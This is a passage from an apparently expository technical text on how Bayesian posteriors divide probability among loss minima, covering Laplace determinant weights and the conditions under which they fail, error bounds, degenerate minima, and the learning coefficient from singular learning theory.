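Two unrelated minima would have exactly the same loss only by coincidence. Ballard and colleagues fitted a five-parameter curve to 100 noisy points and found 89 minima, the best of which had a loss an order of magnitude below the rest. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, all the minima had similar losses. Even small differences matter at low temperature, though. When β = 1,000, a gap of 0.01 in loss reduces the higher minimum's log weight by 10 nats relative to the lower one's.

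Symmetry produces minima with exactly equal losses. Swapping two hidden units of a network along with their connections gives a different parameter setting that computes the same function. The two minima also have the same Hessian determinant, so they get equal weight under a symmetric prior.

Exact ties with different determinants can arise when several settings fit the training data perfectly. Suppose a model with one parameter predicts w³ − w for a single example whose target is 0, and the loss is the squared error. The loss is zero at w = 0, 1 and −1. Its second derivative is 2 at w = 0 and 8 at w = 1 and −1, so with a flat prior the limiting shares of probability are 50%, 25% and 25%.

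Large networks often fit their training data perfectly, and their minima are usually not isolated. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 1,320 parameters on 500 images so that every solution had zero training error and only curvature would distinguish them. With more parameters than examples, such solutions generally form connected surfaces, and the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. The solutions can also differ in loss despite having zero classification error, because under log-loss each correct prediction adds a small loss unless the network gives it a probability of exactly one.

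### Chance differences in the Bayesian posterior

Two minima with the same population risk may have very different total losses on a particular dataset. If the difference between their log-losses on a single data point has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between their total log-likelihoods on n data points has a standard deviation of σ√n, because variances add. In the earlier example with n = 10,000, this is 100 nats if σ = 1.

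For curvatures of 1 and 100, the determinant term is 2.3 nats regardless of n. It would change which minimum has more weight in only about 0.9% of datasets. Even with six examples, the typical difference in loss due to chance is larger than this term.

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove a limit theorem for this situation. It concerns separate models, but we can treat the neighbourhood of each minimum as a model of its own. The evidence for a model is the integral of likelihood times prior over its parameters, which for a neighbourhood is just its unnormalised posterior mass. For two models with the same number of parameters, the log ratio of the evidences is

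(difference in total log-likelihood at the best parameters) + (a remainder that stays bounded as n grows)

The remainder contains the determinants, the prior densities, and the small improvement from refitting each minimum to the training data. Since the first part grows like √n, one of the two models ends up with nearly all the probability. The dataset determines which model this is, and each is equally likely.

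Under log-loss, two settings with the same population risk can give different distributions only if both distributions are wrong, because the true distribution has the lowest possible risk and no other distribution matches it. This offers little reassurance, since few models of real data contain the true distribution.

#### Coins and measurement errors

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, took up the problem because Bayesian methods in biology often give suspiciously high probabilities to particular evolutionary trees. Their simplest example compares two hypotheses about a fair coin, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6. Each toss moves the log odds up or down by ln(1.5), about 0.4 nats. After 1,000 tosses, 27% of datasets give a posterior probability between 1% and 99%. That share falls to 9% after 10,000 tosses and 0.9% after a million. *When are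 Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) likewise describes the log odds between equally wrong models as behaving like a random walk, which means that more data can reverse a near-certain conclusion.

Another of Yang and Zhu's examples has a determinant term. The data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. One model assumes a variance of 4 and the other a variance of about 0.39, and each has its mean as a free parameter. These variances make the two models equally wrong. The curvature of the loss in the mean is one over the assumed variance, or 0.25 and 2.59, so the determinant weights alone would give the models 76% and 24% of the probability. But with 100 observations, the chance difference in log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 16.5 nats, while the determinant terms differ by only 1.2 nats. Yang and Zhu find that as the number of observations grows, each model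 gets all the probability in half of the datasets.

A difference in population risk can also take many observations to show. When Yang and Zhu replaced 0.4 with 0.42 in the coin example, that hypothesis became the better one, by about 0.007 nats per toss. After 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still had a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. The proportion fell below 1% only after more than 11,611 tosses.

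#### Ties that survive new data

The chance difference depends on how similar the two minima's predictions are. Adapting Yang and Zhu's classification of models gives three cases:

| How the tied minima are related | Chance difference in total log-likelihood | Posterior shares for large n |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric copies | none | equal, under a symmetric prior |
| Same predictions at the best fit, different ones nearby | bounded | vary between datasets, with determinants still relevant |
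| Different predictions at the best fit | about σ√n | one minimum gets nearly everything |

In the second case, the two minima gain different amounts from refitting to the training data. The difference is random but does not grow with n, so it may be comparable in size to the determinant term.

Huggins and Miller propose to remedy the third case by resampling the dataset many times with replacement, calculating a posterior for each resampled dataset and averaging the posteriors. If each resampled dataset has far fewer than n points but far more than √n, two tied models each get an average probability of one half. This makes the result stable but does not restore the determinant weights, because chance still outweighs the determinants within each resampled dataset and averaging only balances how often each model is favored.

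### Letting β grow more slowly than n

A higher temperature does restore them. Kuzborskij and colleagues, for example, chose β = n^(1/4). Any β that grows more slowly than √n works, because chance differences contribute about βσ/√n to the log odds. The bound on excess risk in their paper also requires this condition, because it contains a term proportional to β/√n.

However, the posterior is also less sensitive to real differences. At β = 10, a minimum with curvature 1 gets the same weight as one with curvature 100 when its population risk is 0.23 higher. If the gap is 0.01, β must exceed 230 for the minimum with lower risk to get more weight. But with σ = 1 and n = 10,000, chance differences stay below 1 nat only if β is below 100, so no β meets both requirements. Meeting both requires √n above 230, or about 53,000 examples.

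## Checking that the approximation is valid

The determinant formula gives a number at any point where the Hessian determinant is positive, even if the Gaussian approximation behind it is badly wrong there. For large β, the formula is reliable under the conditions listed with Hwang's theorem, which cover the prior, the integrals, the smoothness and curvature of the loss, and its height away from the minima. They also require that the loss reaches its minimum at some finite w and that every minimum lies in the interior of the permitted parameter region. If any of these conditions fails, the weights can be badly wrong.

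### Low loss at infinity

If the data are separable, meaning that some parameter setting classifies every training example correctly, the cross-entropy (log-loss) of a linear classifier has no minimum. Scaling up that setting raises the probability of every correct label, which lowers the loss. For example, if a model with one parameter w gives probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)) to the correct label of every example, its loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)), which approaches zero as w grows but never reaches it. The curvature also approaches zero, so the determinant shrinks the longer the model is trained, and no single value is correct.

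A standard Gaussian prior gives the posterior a peak, but the peak keeps moving as β grows, from w ≈ 5.2 at β = 1,000 to w ≈ 11.4 at β = 1,000,000. Weight decay of fixed strength does give the loss a minimum. Adding 0.01w² to the loss puts the minimum at w ≈ 2.8, where the curvature is about 0.07.

Even if the loss has a minimum, it may fall again far away from it. The loss w²/(1 + w⁴) has its only global minimum at 0, with curvature 2, but it also approaches zero as w goes to ±∞. A Cauchy prior has heavy tails, with density 1/(π(1 + w²)). Replacing w with 1/w changes neither the loss nor this prior distribution, so exactly half the posterior probability lies outside the interval from −1 to 1 for every β. As β grows, that half moves out to distances of order √β. The determinant formula would wrongly give all the probability to the minimum at 0. The formula would be right under a standard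 Gaussian prior, because the far region's mass would then shrink roughly as exp(−√(2β)).

The integral Z(β) can be infinite even if the loss has a well-behaved minimum. The loss w²/(1 + w²) has curvature 2 at zero but never exceeds 1, so with a flat prior the integrand never falls below exp(−β) and its integral over the whole line is infinite. No posterior exists in this case, but the formula still gives the minimum a finite mass. The loss ln(1 + w²) grows without limit, but so slowly that the integral is finite only for β above ½. A prior that integrates to one prevents this problem for any nonnegative loss, because Z(β) is then at most 1.

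For a continuous loss, one assumption about its growth can rule out all of these failures. *Gaussian Approximations for Probability Measures on Rd* (Lu, Stuart and Weber, 2017) assumes that the loss eventually grows at least in proportion to the squared distance from the origin. *On quantitative Laplace-type convergence results for some exponential probability measures* (De Bortoli and Desolneux, 2022) allows any positive power of the distance in place of the square. Weight decay gives quadratic growth whenever the training loss is nonnegative.

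### The prior at the minimum

If the prior is zero at one minimum and positive at another equally deep one, the formula correctly gives the first no share in the limit. If the prior is zero at both, the formula gives 0/0. Suppose there is one parameter, the curvatures are 1 and 100, and the prior near each minimum is proportional to the squared distance from it. The mass near each minimum is then proportional to (βh)^(−3/2), where h is the curvature, so the odds for the flatter minimum are 1,000 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 under a flat prior.

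An infinite prior density has the opposite effect. If the density behaves like 1/√|w| near zero, the mass of a minimum at zero falls as β^(−1/4) rather than β^(−1/2). As β grows, all the probability therefore concentrates at that minimum rather than at equally deep minima elsewhere, whatever their curvatures. If the density only jumps at a minimum, say from 1 on the left to 3 on the right, the approximation still works with the average, 2.

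### Kinks

Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Its kink at zero can create kinks in the loss. The problem is severe for the hinge loss, which is zero once a prediction is correct by a sufficient margin and rises linearly otherwise. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) proves that with this loss, every local minimum of the networks it studies either lies at a kink or belongs to a region where the loss is constant. The determinant formula applies to neither kind of minimum, because the Hessian doesn't exist at a kink and is zero where the loss is constant.

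A V-shaped minimum with loss |w| and a flat prior has mass 2/β, twice that of the earlier boundary minimum with slope 1. Its mass therefore also shrinks relative to that of smooth minima as β grows.

Milder kinks are easier to miss. Suppose the slope is continuous but the curvature jumps from 1 on the left of the minimum to 100 on the right. Each side contributes half of its own Gaussian, so the mass is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 times that of a smooth minimum with curvature 1. Automatic differentiation software typically returns the curvature on one side without a warning, which would make this factor either 1 or 0.1.

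### Minima on a boundary

If a parameter cannot be negative and the loss has its minimum at zero with zero slope, only half the Gaussian lies in the allowed region. The formula therefore overestimates the mass of the minimum by a factor of two.

With two such parameters and a minimum at the corner, the fraction depends on the whole Hessian. It is 25% for the Hessian (4, 0; 0, 4) but about 15% for (5, 3; 3, 5). Both determinants are 16, so the formula gives the two minima equal weight, but the first should get about 1.7 times the weight of the second.

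If the loss already slopes upwards at the boundary, the mass falls as 1/β, as in the earlier example of a variance. *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (2012) shows that the posterior then includes gamma distributions whose form depends on the prior near the boundary. Suppose the prior behaves like w^(a−1) near zero and the loss has slope s there. The posterior is then proportional to w^(a−1) exp(−βsw). This is an unnormalised gamma density with mass Γ(a)/(βs)^a, where Γ is the gamma function. For a flat prior, a = 1 and the mass is 1/(βs).

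Equally deep minima with the same number of sloping boundary parameters can still be compared. If the prior is positive and continuous at each of them, the weight of each is proportional to

prior(w*) · det(H_interior)^(−1/2) / (product of the boundary slopes)

where H_interior contains only the second derivatives for the other parameters.

### The eigenvalues of the Hessian

Confirming that a point is a minimum requires checking the sign of each eigenvalue of the Hessian, because the determinant is also positive when an even number of eigenvalues are negative and the rest are positive. For example, the Hessian (−1, 0; 0, −1) has determinant 1 but describes a maximum. A training run that stops at a saddle point could therefore produce a plausible but meaningless weight.

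If an eigenvalue is zero, the minimum is degenerate and needs a different calculation. A very small positive eigenvalue can also make the approximation inaccurate at finite β. With β = 1,000 and an eigenvalue of 0.000001, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 32 in that direction, and few losses stay quadratic over that distance.

### Errors in shape and errors in weight

When all the conditions hold, the approximation can still be inaccurate at finite β. The posterior around a minimum may not look much like the Gaussian, and the minimum's share of the probability may be wrong. Lu and colleagues separate these two errors for a mixture of Gaussians centred at well-separated minima that are exactly tied. As β grows, the KL divergence of the mixture from the posterior tends to

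Σ_i share_i · KL(Gaussian used at w_i, correct Gaussian at w_i) + KL(shares used, determinant weights)

In the earlier example, where the minima have curvatures 1 and 100, the correct shares are 10/11 and 1/11. A mixture with the right Gaussians but equal shares has an error of 0.55 nats, all from the second term. A mixture with the right shares but twice the correct variance at both minima has an error of 0.15 nats, all from the first term. A single correct Gaussian has an error of only 0.10 nats at the flatter minimum, but 2.4 nats at the sharper one.

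The errors of the Laplace approximation itself shrink at different rates. For one parameter and a flat prior, the true mass of a minimum is approximately the Gaussian mass times

1 + (1/β) · [5t²/(24h³) − q/(8h²)]

where h, t and q are the second, third and fourth derivatives of the loss there. The cubic term in the loss makes the posterior lopsided, which is an effect of order 1/√β. However, to that order it adds as much mass on one side of the minimum as it removes on the other, so the total mass changes only at order 1/β.

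The earlier loss x² exp(x) has h = 2, t = 6 and q = 12 at its minimum. At β = 100, the posterior near that minimum differs from the Gaussian by about 2.8% in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The Gaussian estimate of the mass near the minimum is off by only 0.56%, which is why the minimum's share was 50.1% rather than exactly half.

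Katsevich (2024) proves in *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions* that with d parameters the relative error in the mass is of order d²/β, provided the higher derivatives are not too large. Katsevich (2023) finds in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* that the error in the shape is of order d/√β, and gives an example where the order cannot be smaller. If d/√β is 0.1, the shape could be off by roughly 10% and the mass by 1%, depending on the derivatives. When two minima are compared, their mass errors partly cancel if their higher derivatives are similar, and cancel completely if the minima are symmetric copies.

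### Guarantees at finite β

Orders of magnitude leave out the constants, which can be large. Egéa and colleagues prove an explicit bound for posteriors with several minima. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which is at least as large as the total variation distance and never exceeds √2. For large enough n, the distance between the posterior and their Gaussian mixture is at most

14 · d^(3/2) · M / (√n · ρ³)

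As before, d is the number of parameters and n is the paper's symbol for β. Every Hessian eigenvalue at every minimum must be at least ρ². M limits how fast the curvature changes near each minimum. The third derivative there is at most 6M in any direction, so the cubic term in the loss is at most M times the cubed distance from the minimum. The loss in this bound includes the prior as the added term −ln(prior)/n.

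Suppose d = 100 and M/ρ³ = 1. The bound is then 14,000/√n, so it guarantees an error of 0.1 only when n reaches about 2 × 10^10. Below about 10^8 it exceeds √2 and guarantees nothing. The simplified bound also requires n to reach a separate threshold, but with two minima this is only about 2 × 10^8. If the smallest eigenvalue were 100 times lower and M stayed the same, M/ρ³ would be 1,000 and the n needed for the same guarantee would rise by a factor of a million.

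The bound also requires the posterior to have light tails, meaning that outside the neighbourhoods of the minima its density is no higher than the corresponding sum of Gaussians. Egéa and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian posteriors do not always satisfy this. Their second theorem allows heavier tails and still gives an error of order 1/√n, but with a constant that grows exponentially with d. Both results concern mixtures whose weights include depth, not the determinant weights alone.

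#### Bounds for a single minimum

Guarantees for a single minimum are much stronger. Katsevich and Spokoiny (2025), in *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation*, bound the total variation distance by the product of two factors, plus the probability in the tails. One factor measures the third derivatives and usually shrinks as 1/√n. The other is an effective dimension of at most d. If the effective dimension is taken to be d and the tails are negligible, the bound for the case above is 600/√n. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 then requires n = 3.6 × 10^7, about 540 times smaller than with the bound for several minima, though total variation is also a less demanding measure.

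The effective dimension roughly counts the directions in which the data constrain the parameters more than the prior does. Suppose the data contribute a curvature of n/k² to the k-th parameter and the prior contributes k². For n = 1,000,000 the two are equal at k ≈ 32, and the effective dimension is about 35, even if the model has a million parameters. Both the effective dimension and the third-derivative factor depend on how distance is measured, and lowering the first tends to raise the second, so Katsevich and Spokoiny look for the measure that best balances them. In a problem of recovering a function from noisy indirect measurements, this improves on earlier bounds by an order of magnitude.

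Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, give bounds on the approximation's error that a user can calculate from the data without knowing the true parameters. They also bound the errors in the posterior's mean and covariance, which can be large even when the total variation distance is small. For example, if 1% of the probability lies 1,000 units away, the total variation distance may be only 0.01, but the mean moves by 10. They assume, among other things, a unique best-fitting setting, so with several minima a user would have to treat each neighbourhood separately. This would check the approximation to the posterior's shape near each minimum, but not how much of the total probability lies there.

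These bounds are also hard to calculate for large models. They depend on the largest third derivative over all directions, and Katsevich notes that the time needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For the leading part of the error, Katsevich gives a bound that can be computed in polynomial time.

#### Measuring the error by sampling

Another option is to measure the error with the independent Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which draws proposals from the Gaussian mixture and accepts or rejects each one so that the resulting sequence follows the true posterior. Egéa and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the average rejection rate is between one and two times the total variation distance between the mixture and the posterior. A rejection rate of 10% therefore puts the distance between 0.05 and 0.1.

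In a test on a network with two hidden units and seven parameters, whose posterior has eight peaks, the rejection rate fell as 1/√n, as the theory predicts. The check can fail to detect that the mixture omits a minimum, because the mixture may never propose a point near it. The rejection rate would then look low even if most of the probability were at the missing minimum.

### Before the Gaussian limit

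As β grows, a posterior can concentrate tightly around the minima of the loss long before the determinant weights become accurate. With curvatures of about 1, a typical draw lies about √(d/β) from the minimum, which is small once β is much larger than d. Accurate weights generally require β to be much larger than d².

A loss with d = 1,000 parameters has two equally deep minima, A and B, and the prior is flat. Near A the loss is exactly ½‖w − w_A‖², and near B it is ½‖w − w_B‖² + ‖w − w_B‖⁴/24. The Hessian at each minimum is the identity matrix, so the determinant weights are equal. But at the typical distance from B, the quartic term multiplied by β is about d²/(24β), which lowers the log mass of B by roughly that amount.

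| β | Typical distance from the minimum | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 51.0% | 49.0% |

Checking the quadratic approximation one direction at a time would miss the problem. At β = 10,000, a step of one standard deviation along a single axis has length 0.01, and the fourth-order term changes the exponent by only about 0.000004. A random draw moves along all 1,000 axes at once, so it lands much farther from the minimum.

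Katsevich and Katsevich (2026), in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*, show how to correct the mass in this range. They expand its logarithm as

log mass = log of the Gaussian mass + b₁/β + b₂/β² + …

where b₁ is at most of order d², b₂ of order d³, and so on. With d = 1,000 and β = 100,000, the error without any correction is of order d²/β = 10. The first correction reduces it to order d³/β² = 0.1, and the second to order 0.001. In the example of A and B, the first correction alone gives all three rows of the table to within about 0.1 percentage points.

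The theorem requires a single nondegenerate minimum and derivatives that stay bounded as d grows, so a loss with several minima needs a separate correction for the neighbourhood of each one. The first correction depends on third and fourth derivatives as well as the Hessian. A model with 1,000 parameters has about 167 million distinct third derivatives, though the correction uses only certain sums of them.

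Wang, Chen and Chewi (2026), in *Sampling from Constrained Gibbs Measures*, study the same range when some parameters (non-regular) lie on a boundary and the others (regular) do not. With d₀ regular and d₁ non-regular parameters, nearly all the probability lies where the regular ones are within about √(d₀/β) of the minimum and the non-regular ones are within about log(d₁)/β of the boundary. For 1,000 regular parameters and β = 1,000,000, the first distance is about 0.03 and the second is a few millionths.

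Wang and colleagues prove that the posterior inside this region is close to a product of simple distributions, even if it does not resemble its Gaussian and exponential limit. The distribution of the regular parameters has a single peak and falls off at least as fast as a Gaussian, and each non-regular parameter has a nearly exponential distribution. Langevin dynamics, the process that SGLD approximates, can therefore sample from the region quickly if it starts there. The result requires β to be much larger than d₀ times d₁. With ten non-regular parameters and 1,000 regular ones, β would have to be well above 10,000. The result also assumes a unique global minimum, so it does not determine how the probability is divided among several minima.

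## Handling connected and degenerate minima

When a network with more parameters than training examples fits those examples perfectly, its Hessian has at least one eigenvalue equal to zero. Every such minimum gets an infinite determinant weight, so we cannot use the formula to compare these minima.

To see where the zeros come from, suppose the loss is half the average of r_i(w)², where the residual r_i is the network's error on example i. The Hessian is then the average over the examples of

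∇r_i ∇r_iᵀ + r_i ∇²r_i

where ∇r_i is the vector of first derivatives of r_i and ∇²r_i the matrix of second derivatives. At a perfect fit every residual is zero, so the second term vanishes. The first term curves the loss only in the direction of ∇r_i, so n examples produce at most n positive eigenvalues. With 1,000 parameters, one output and 100 examples, at least 900 eigenvalues are zero. De Bortoli and Desolneux make the same point about any loss of the form ‖F(w)‖²: where F is zero, the Hessian can be invertible only if F has at least as many components as w.

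A zero eigenvalue of the Hessian can mean that the loss is exactly constant along some path through the minimum, or that it rises more slowly than a parabola. If the minima form a smooth surface, a version of the determinant weight still applies. Where the loss rises more slowly than a parabola, the mass near the minimum shrinks at a different rate as β grows, and for large β that rate matters more than any determinant.

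### Surfaces of minima

Hwang's 1980 paper covered minima that form surfaces, and Hasenpflug and colleagues restate the theorem with a prior and add convergence rates. They assume that the minima form finitely many separate surfaces, each smooth and compact (bounded, with no missing edge points). For a surface of dimension k, the normal Hessian H⊥ contains the second derivatives in only the d − k directions perpendicular to the surface, and it must be positive definite at every point of the surface.

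The calculation surrounds the surface with a thin tube and cuts the tube into perpendicular slices, one through each point u of the surface. Within a slice the minimum is isolated, so the usual Gaussian integral applies, with d − k directions instead of d. Adding up the slices gives

mass ≈ exp(−βL) · (2π/β)^((d−k)/2) · ∫ prior(u) det(H⊥(u))^(−1/2) dS(u)

where dS is length on a curve, area on a two-dimensional surface, and so on. If the surface bends, the slices fan out on one side and crowd together on the other, but this distortion disappears as the posterior closes in on the surface.

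The power of β depends on k, so among equally deep surfaces, only those of the highest dimension have nonzero probability in the limit. The probability density on these surfaces is proportional to prior(u) · det(H⊥(u))^(−1/2). An isolated minimum is a surface of dimension zero, so the ordinary determinant weights are a special case.

For example, suppose a loss with two parameters reaches its minimum on a circle of radius 1 and at a separate point. The normal curvature is 1 everywhere on the circle, the Hessian at the point is the identity matrix, and the prior is flat. At β = 10,000 the circle has mass 0.16 and the point 0.0006, a ratio of 250 to 1. Lowering both curvatures at the point to 0.01 would cut the ratio to 2.5 to 1, but the ratio grows as √β, so the point's share of the mass still goes to zero as β → ∞. If two circles of minima have the same normal curvature, their masses are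 proportional to their lengths.

Hasenpflug and colleagues measure the approach to the limit by the p-Wasserstein distance. For a given way of moving one distribution's probability to match the other's, average the p-th power of the distance moved and take the p-th root; the p-Wasserstein distance is the smallest value this can have. They prove that it is at most a constant times β^(−1/(2p)). The example of the circle and the point shows why p appears. At finite β, the point still has a probability of about 1/√(2πβ), which must be moved a fixed distance to the circle, and the p-th root of that probability is of order β^(−1/(2p)).

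The rate improves to β^(−1/2) for every p if all the surfaces have the same dimension and no part of them ever receives more probability than it has in the limit. The loss ½(‖w‖ − 1)², whose minima form a sphere, meets this condition, and its limit is the uniform distribution on that sphere. The earlier loss with minima at 0 and 2 seems to violate it, because the minimum at 0 has slightly more than half the probability when β is finite and exactly half in the limit. In Hasenpflug and colleagues' numerical estimates for that loss, the distance with p = 3 falls only as β^(−1/3).

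### The curve ab = 1

A very small network shows how the pieces of the formula interact. It multiplies its input by a and the result by b, and its only training example has input 1 and target 1:

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The loss is zero on the curve b = 1/a, which has one branch for positive a and one for negative a. On this curve the Hessian is (b², 1; 1, a²), and its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0. Its eigenvalues are 0 along the curve and a² + b² across it.

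The normal curvature is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so the posterior density per unit length is about seven times higher at the first point. This looks like a preference for balanced weights. But the curve is also longer where it is sharper, because a small change da in a moves the point a distance of √(a² + b²) · da/|a| along it. The weight of that stretch is therefore

(a² + b²)^(−1/2) · √(a² + b²) · da/|a| = da/|a|

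and the curvature cancels. The stretch from a = 1 to a = 2 has the same weight as the stretch from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Curvature alone prefers no scale.

We can check this without the theorem by integrating exp(−βL) over b. For fixed a, the loss is exactly quadratic in b with curvature a², so the integral is √(2π/β)/|a| at every β.

The integral of da/|a| diverges at both ends of each branch, so a flat prior gives no posterior. A standard Gaussian prior multiplies the weight by exp(−(a² + 1/a²)/2) and makes the total finite. In the limit of large β, 89% of the probability on the positive branch lies between a = ½ and a = 2. This concentration around balanced weights comes entirely from the prior. Weak weight decay of fixed strength leaves only two isolated minima, near (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

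The theorem of Hasenpflug and colleagues does not cover this example because the curve is unbounded and so not compact, although the direct integral gives the same answer. De Bortoli and Desolneux also exclude it, by requiring ‖F‖ to grow with distance from the origin, but their formula is useful here. For a loss ‖F(w)‖^k with a flat prior, they show that the limiting density on a surface of zeros is inversely proportional to √det(DF DFᵀ), where DF is the matrix of first derivatives of F. With F = ab − 1, this square root is √(a² + b²), as above. With n residuals, DF DFᵀ is an n-by-n matrix, which may be far smaller than the Hessian.

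De Bortoli and Desolneux's limit is the same for every power k. The loss (ab − 1)⁴ has no curvature along or across its curve of minima, ab = 1, so even the normal Hessian is zero, but the weights along the curve are the same as for (ab − 1)². Their bound on the distance from the limit is a multiple of β^(−1/k), so it shrinks more slowly for the fourth power, as β^(−1/4) instead of β^(−1/2).

### Minima flatter than a parabola

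The speed becomes decisive when minima of different flatness compete. Take one parameter, a flat prior, and two well-separated minima of equal depth. Near one the loss is w²/2 and near the other it is w⁴, with w measured from the minimum in each case. The masses are

∫ exp(−βw²/2) dw = 2.51 β^(−1/2) and ∫ exp(−βw⁴) dw = 1.81 β^(−1/4)

| β | Mass at w²/2 | Mass at w⁴ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
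| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.18 | 7.2 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00025 | 0.018 | 72 |

The ratio of the quartic minimum's mass to the quadratic minimum's grows as β^(1/4), so the quartic minimum gets all the probability in the limit. Its infinite determinant weight correctly predicts this limit but doesn't give the odds at any particular β. The quadratic minimum can have more mass even when β is large. If its curvature were 0.01 instead of 1, its mass would be ten times larger, and it would remain the more probable minimum until β reached about 37,000.

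With several parameters, a minimum can be quadratic in some directions and flatter in others. In *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum*, Pierre Bras gives a procedure that finds the right scale for each direction:

1. Separate the directions with positive curvature from those in which the Hessian is zero. The posterior has width of order β^(−1/2) in the former.
2. Among the remaining directions, use the fourth derivatives to separate those in which the loss rises as a fourth power. The width there is of order β^(−1/4).
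3. Continue with the sixth and eighth derivatives, which give widths of order β^(−1/6) and β^(−1/8).
4. Rescale each direction by its width, and keep only the terms of the loss that are then of order 1/β.

The terms from the last step form the function g that Athreya and Hwang's theorem requires, and the integral of exp(−g) replaces the determinant.

Cross terms can remain after the rescaling. In Bras's example, the loss x² + y⁴ + xy², x has width β^(−1/2) and y has width β^(−1/4), so xy² is of order 1/β, like the other two terms. The mass is proportional to β^(−3/4). Dropping the cross term would leave this power unchanged but make the calculated mass 7% too small.

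A minimum's weight falls as a power of β, and each quadratic direction adds ½ to that power while each quartic direction adds ¼. Suppose minimum A has 1,000 quadratic directions. Minimum B has 999, each 1% more sharply curved than its counterpart at A, and one direction where the loss is w⁴ instead of w²/2. B's weight falls more slowly as β grows, but the difference in curvature favours A by a factor of about 144, so B outweighs A only when β exceeds 1.6 billion. With 100 quartic directions instead of one, B's weight relative to A's would grow as β^25.

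#### Where the expansion fails

The procedure always works when the loss rises at least as fast as an eighth power, provided that g grows without limit in every direction. It can fail when the loss rises only as a tenth or higher power. For x⁴ + x²y⁴ + y¹⁰, it assigns x the width β^(−1/4) and y the width β^(−1/10). At those widths the middle term is of order β^(−9/10), which is much larger than 1/β, so the posterior is narrower than the procedure predicts. The correct width for y is β^(−1/8), which makes the first two terms comparable and the last one negligible. The mass therefore falls as β^(−3/8) instead of β^(−7/20).

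A curved valley causes a different failure, because no choice of straight axes at the minimum can capture the curve. The loss (x − y²)² + x⁶ has a single minimum at the origin, but the procedure keeps only (x − y²)², which is zero along a whole parabola, so the integral of exp(−g) is infinite. Bras calculates the mass directly and finds that it falls as β^(−7/12). The posterior spreads along the parabola, where the loss is only y¹², to a distance of order β^(−1/12), and its width across the parabola is of order β^(−1/2). Multiplying the two gives β^(−7/12).

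### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, covers all the cases above in which the mass falls as a power of β. It starts from the volume of low loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum w*. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum behaves like

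V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

The learning coefficient λ is a positive rational number and the multiplicity m is a positive whole number. (Here λ without a subscript is no longer the strength of weight decay.) The corresponding posterior mass is

mass ≈ C · exp(−βL) · β^(−λ) · (ln β)^(m−1)

where C does not depend on β. At a nondegenerate minimum λ = d/2 and m = 1, and C contains the determinant. On a smooth surface of dimension k with a positive definite normal Hessian, λ = (d − k)/2.

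| Loss near the minimum | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| w²/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 |
| ½(ab − 1)² | 1/2 | 1 |
| ½(ab)² | 1/2 | 2 |
| x⁴ + x²y⁴ + y¹⁰ | 3/8 | 1 |
| (x − y²)² + x⁶ | 7/12 | 1 |

The general method for finding λ is to change coordinates until the loss becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · …, up to a positive factor that does not affect the result. A theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that such coordinates exist. The change of coordinates also multiplies volumes by a product of powers, u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) · …. λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that share this smallest ratio.

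The loss x² + y² is a simple test. Substituting x = u and y = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies volumes by |u|, so the ratio for u is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. This equals d/2, the correct value for a nondegenerate minimum with d = 2 parameters.

#### Crossing surfaces

Changing the target from 1 to 0 in the earlier small network gives the loss ½(ab)². Its minima form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0. The manifold theorem does not apply at the origin, where the lines cross. Both coordinates have the ratio ½, so m = 2.

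Suppose the prior is uniform for a and b between −1 and 1. The posterior probability that both are within 0.1 of zero is 14% at β = 10,000 and 53% at β = 100,000,000, compared with 1% under the prior. As β goes to infinity, all the probability gathers at the crossing, but only logarithmically fast. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) describes how, in general, the posterior concentrates on the most singular part of the set of minima.

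#### What decides between minima

Taking logarithms of the mass gives, for two minima,

log odds of w₁ over w₂ = β(L₂ − L₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁) ln β + (m₁ − m₂) ln ln β + constant

For large β, depth matters most, then the learning coefficient λ, then the multiplicity. Determinants and prior densities affect only the constant. At β = 10,000, lowering λ by 1 multiplies the mass by 10,000, enough to offset a loss that is 0.0009 higher. For this reason, Lau and colleagues object to measuring flatness in neural networks by log det(H), which is undefined there, but they accept that a Laplace formula remains valid for a very benign kind of degeneracy.

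For the Bayesian posterior, the comparison also requires the tied minima to make the same predictions. Watanabe's theory assumes this, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. If the predictions differ, the chance differences in fit described earlier eventually exceed a term that grows only as ln n. In the earlier example with n = 10,000, the 100-nat difference in fit has the same effect as a gap of about 11 in λ.

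A low learning coefficient does not necessarily mean that the learned function is simple in any everyday sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter between 0 and 1 that outputs

w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

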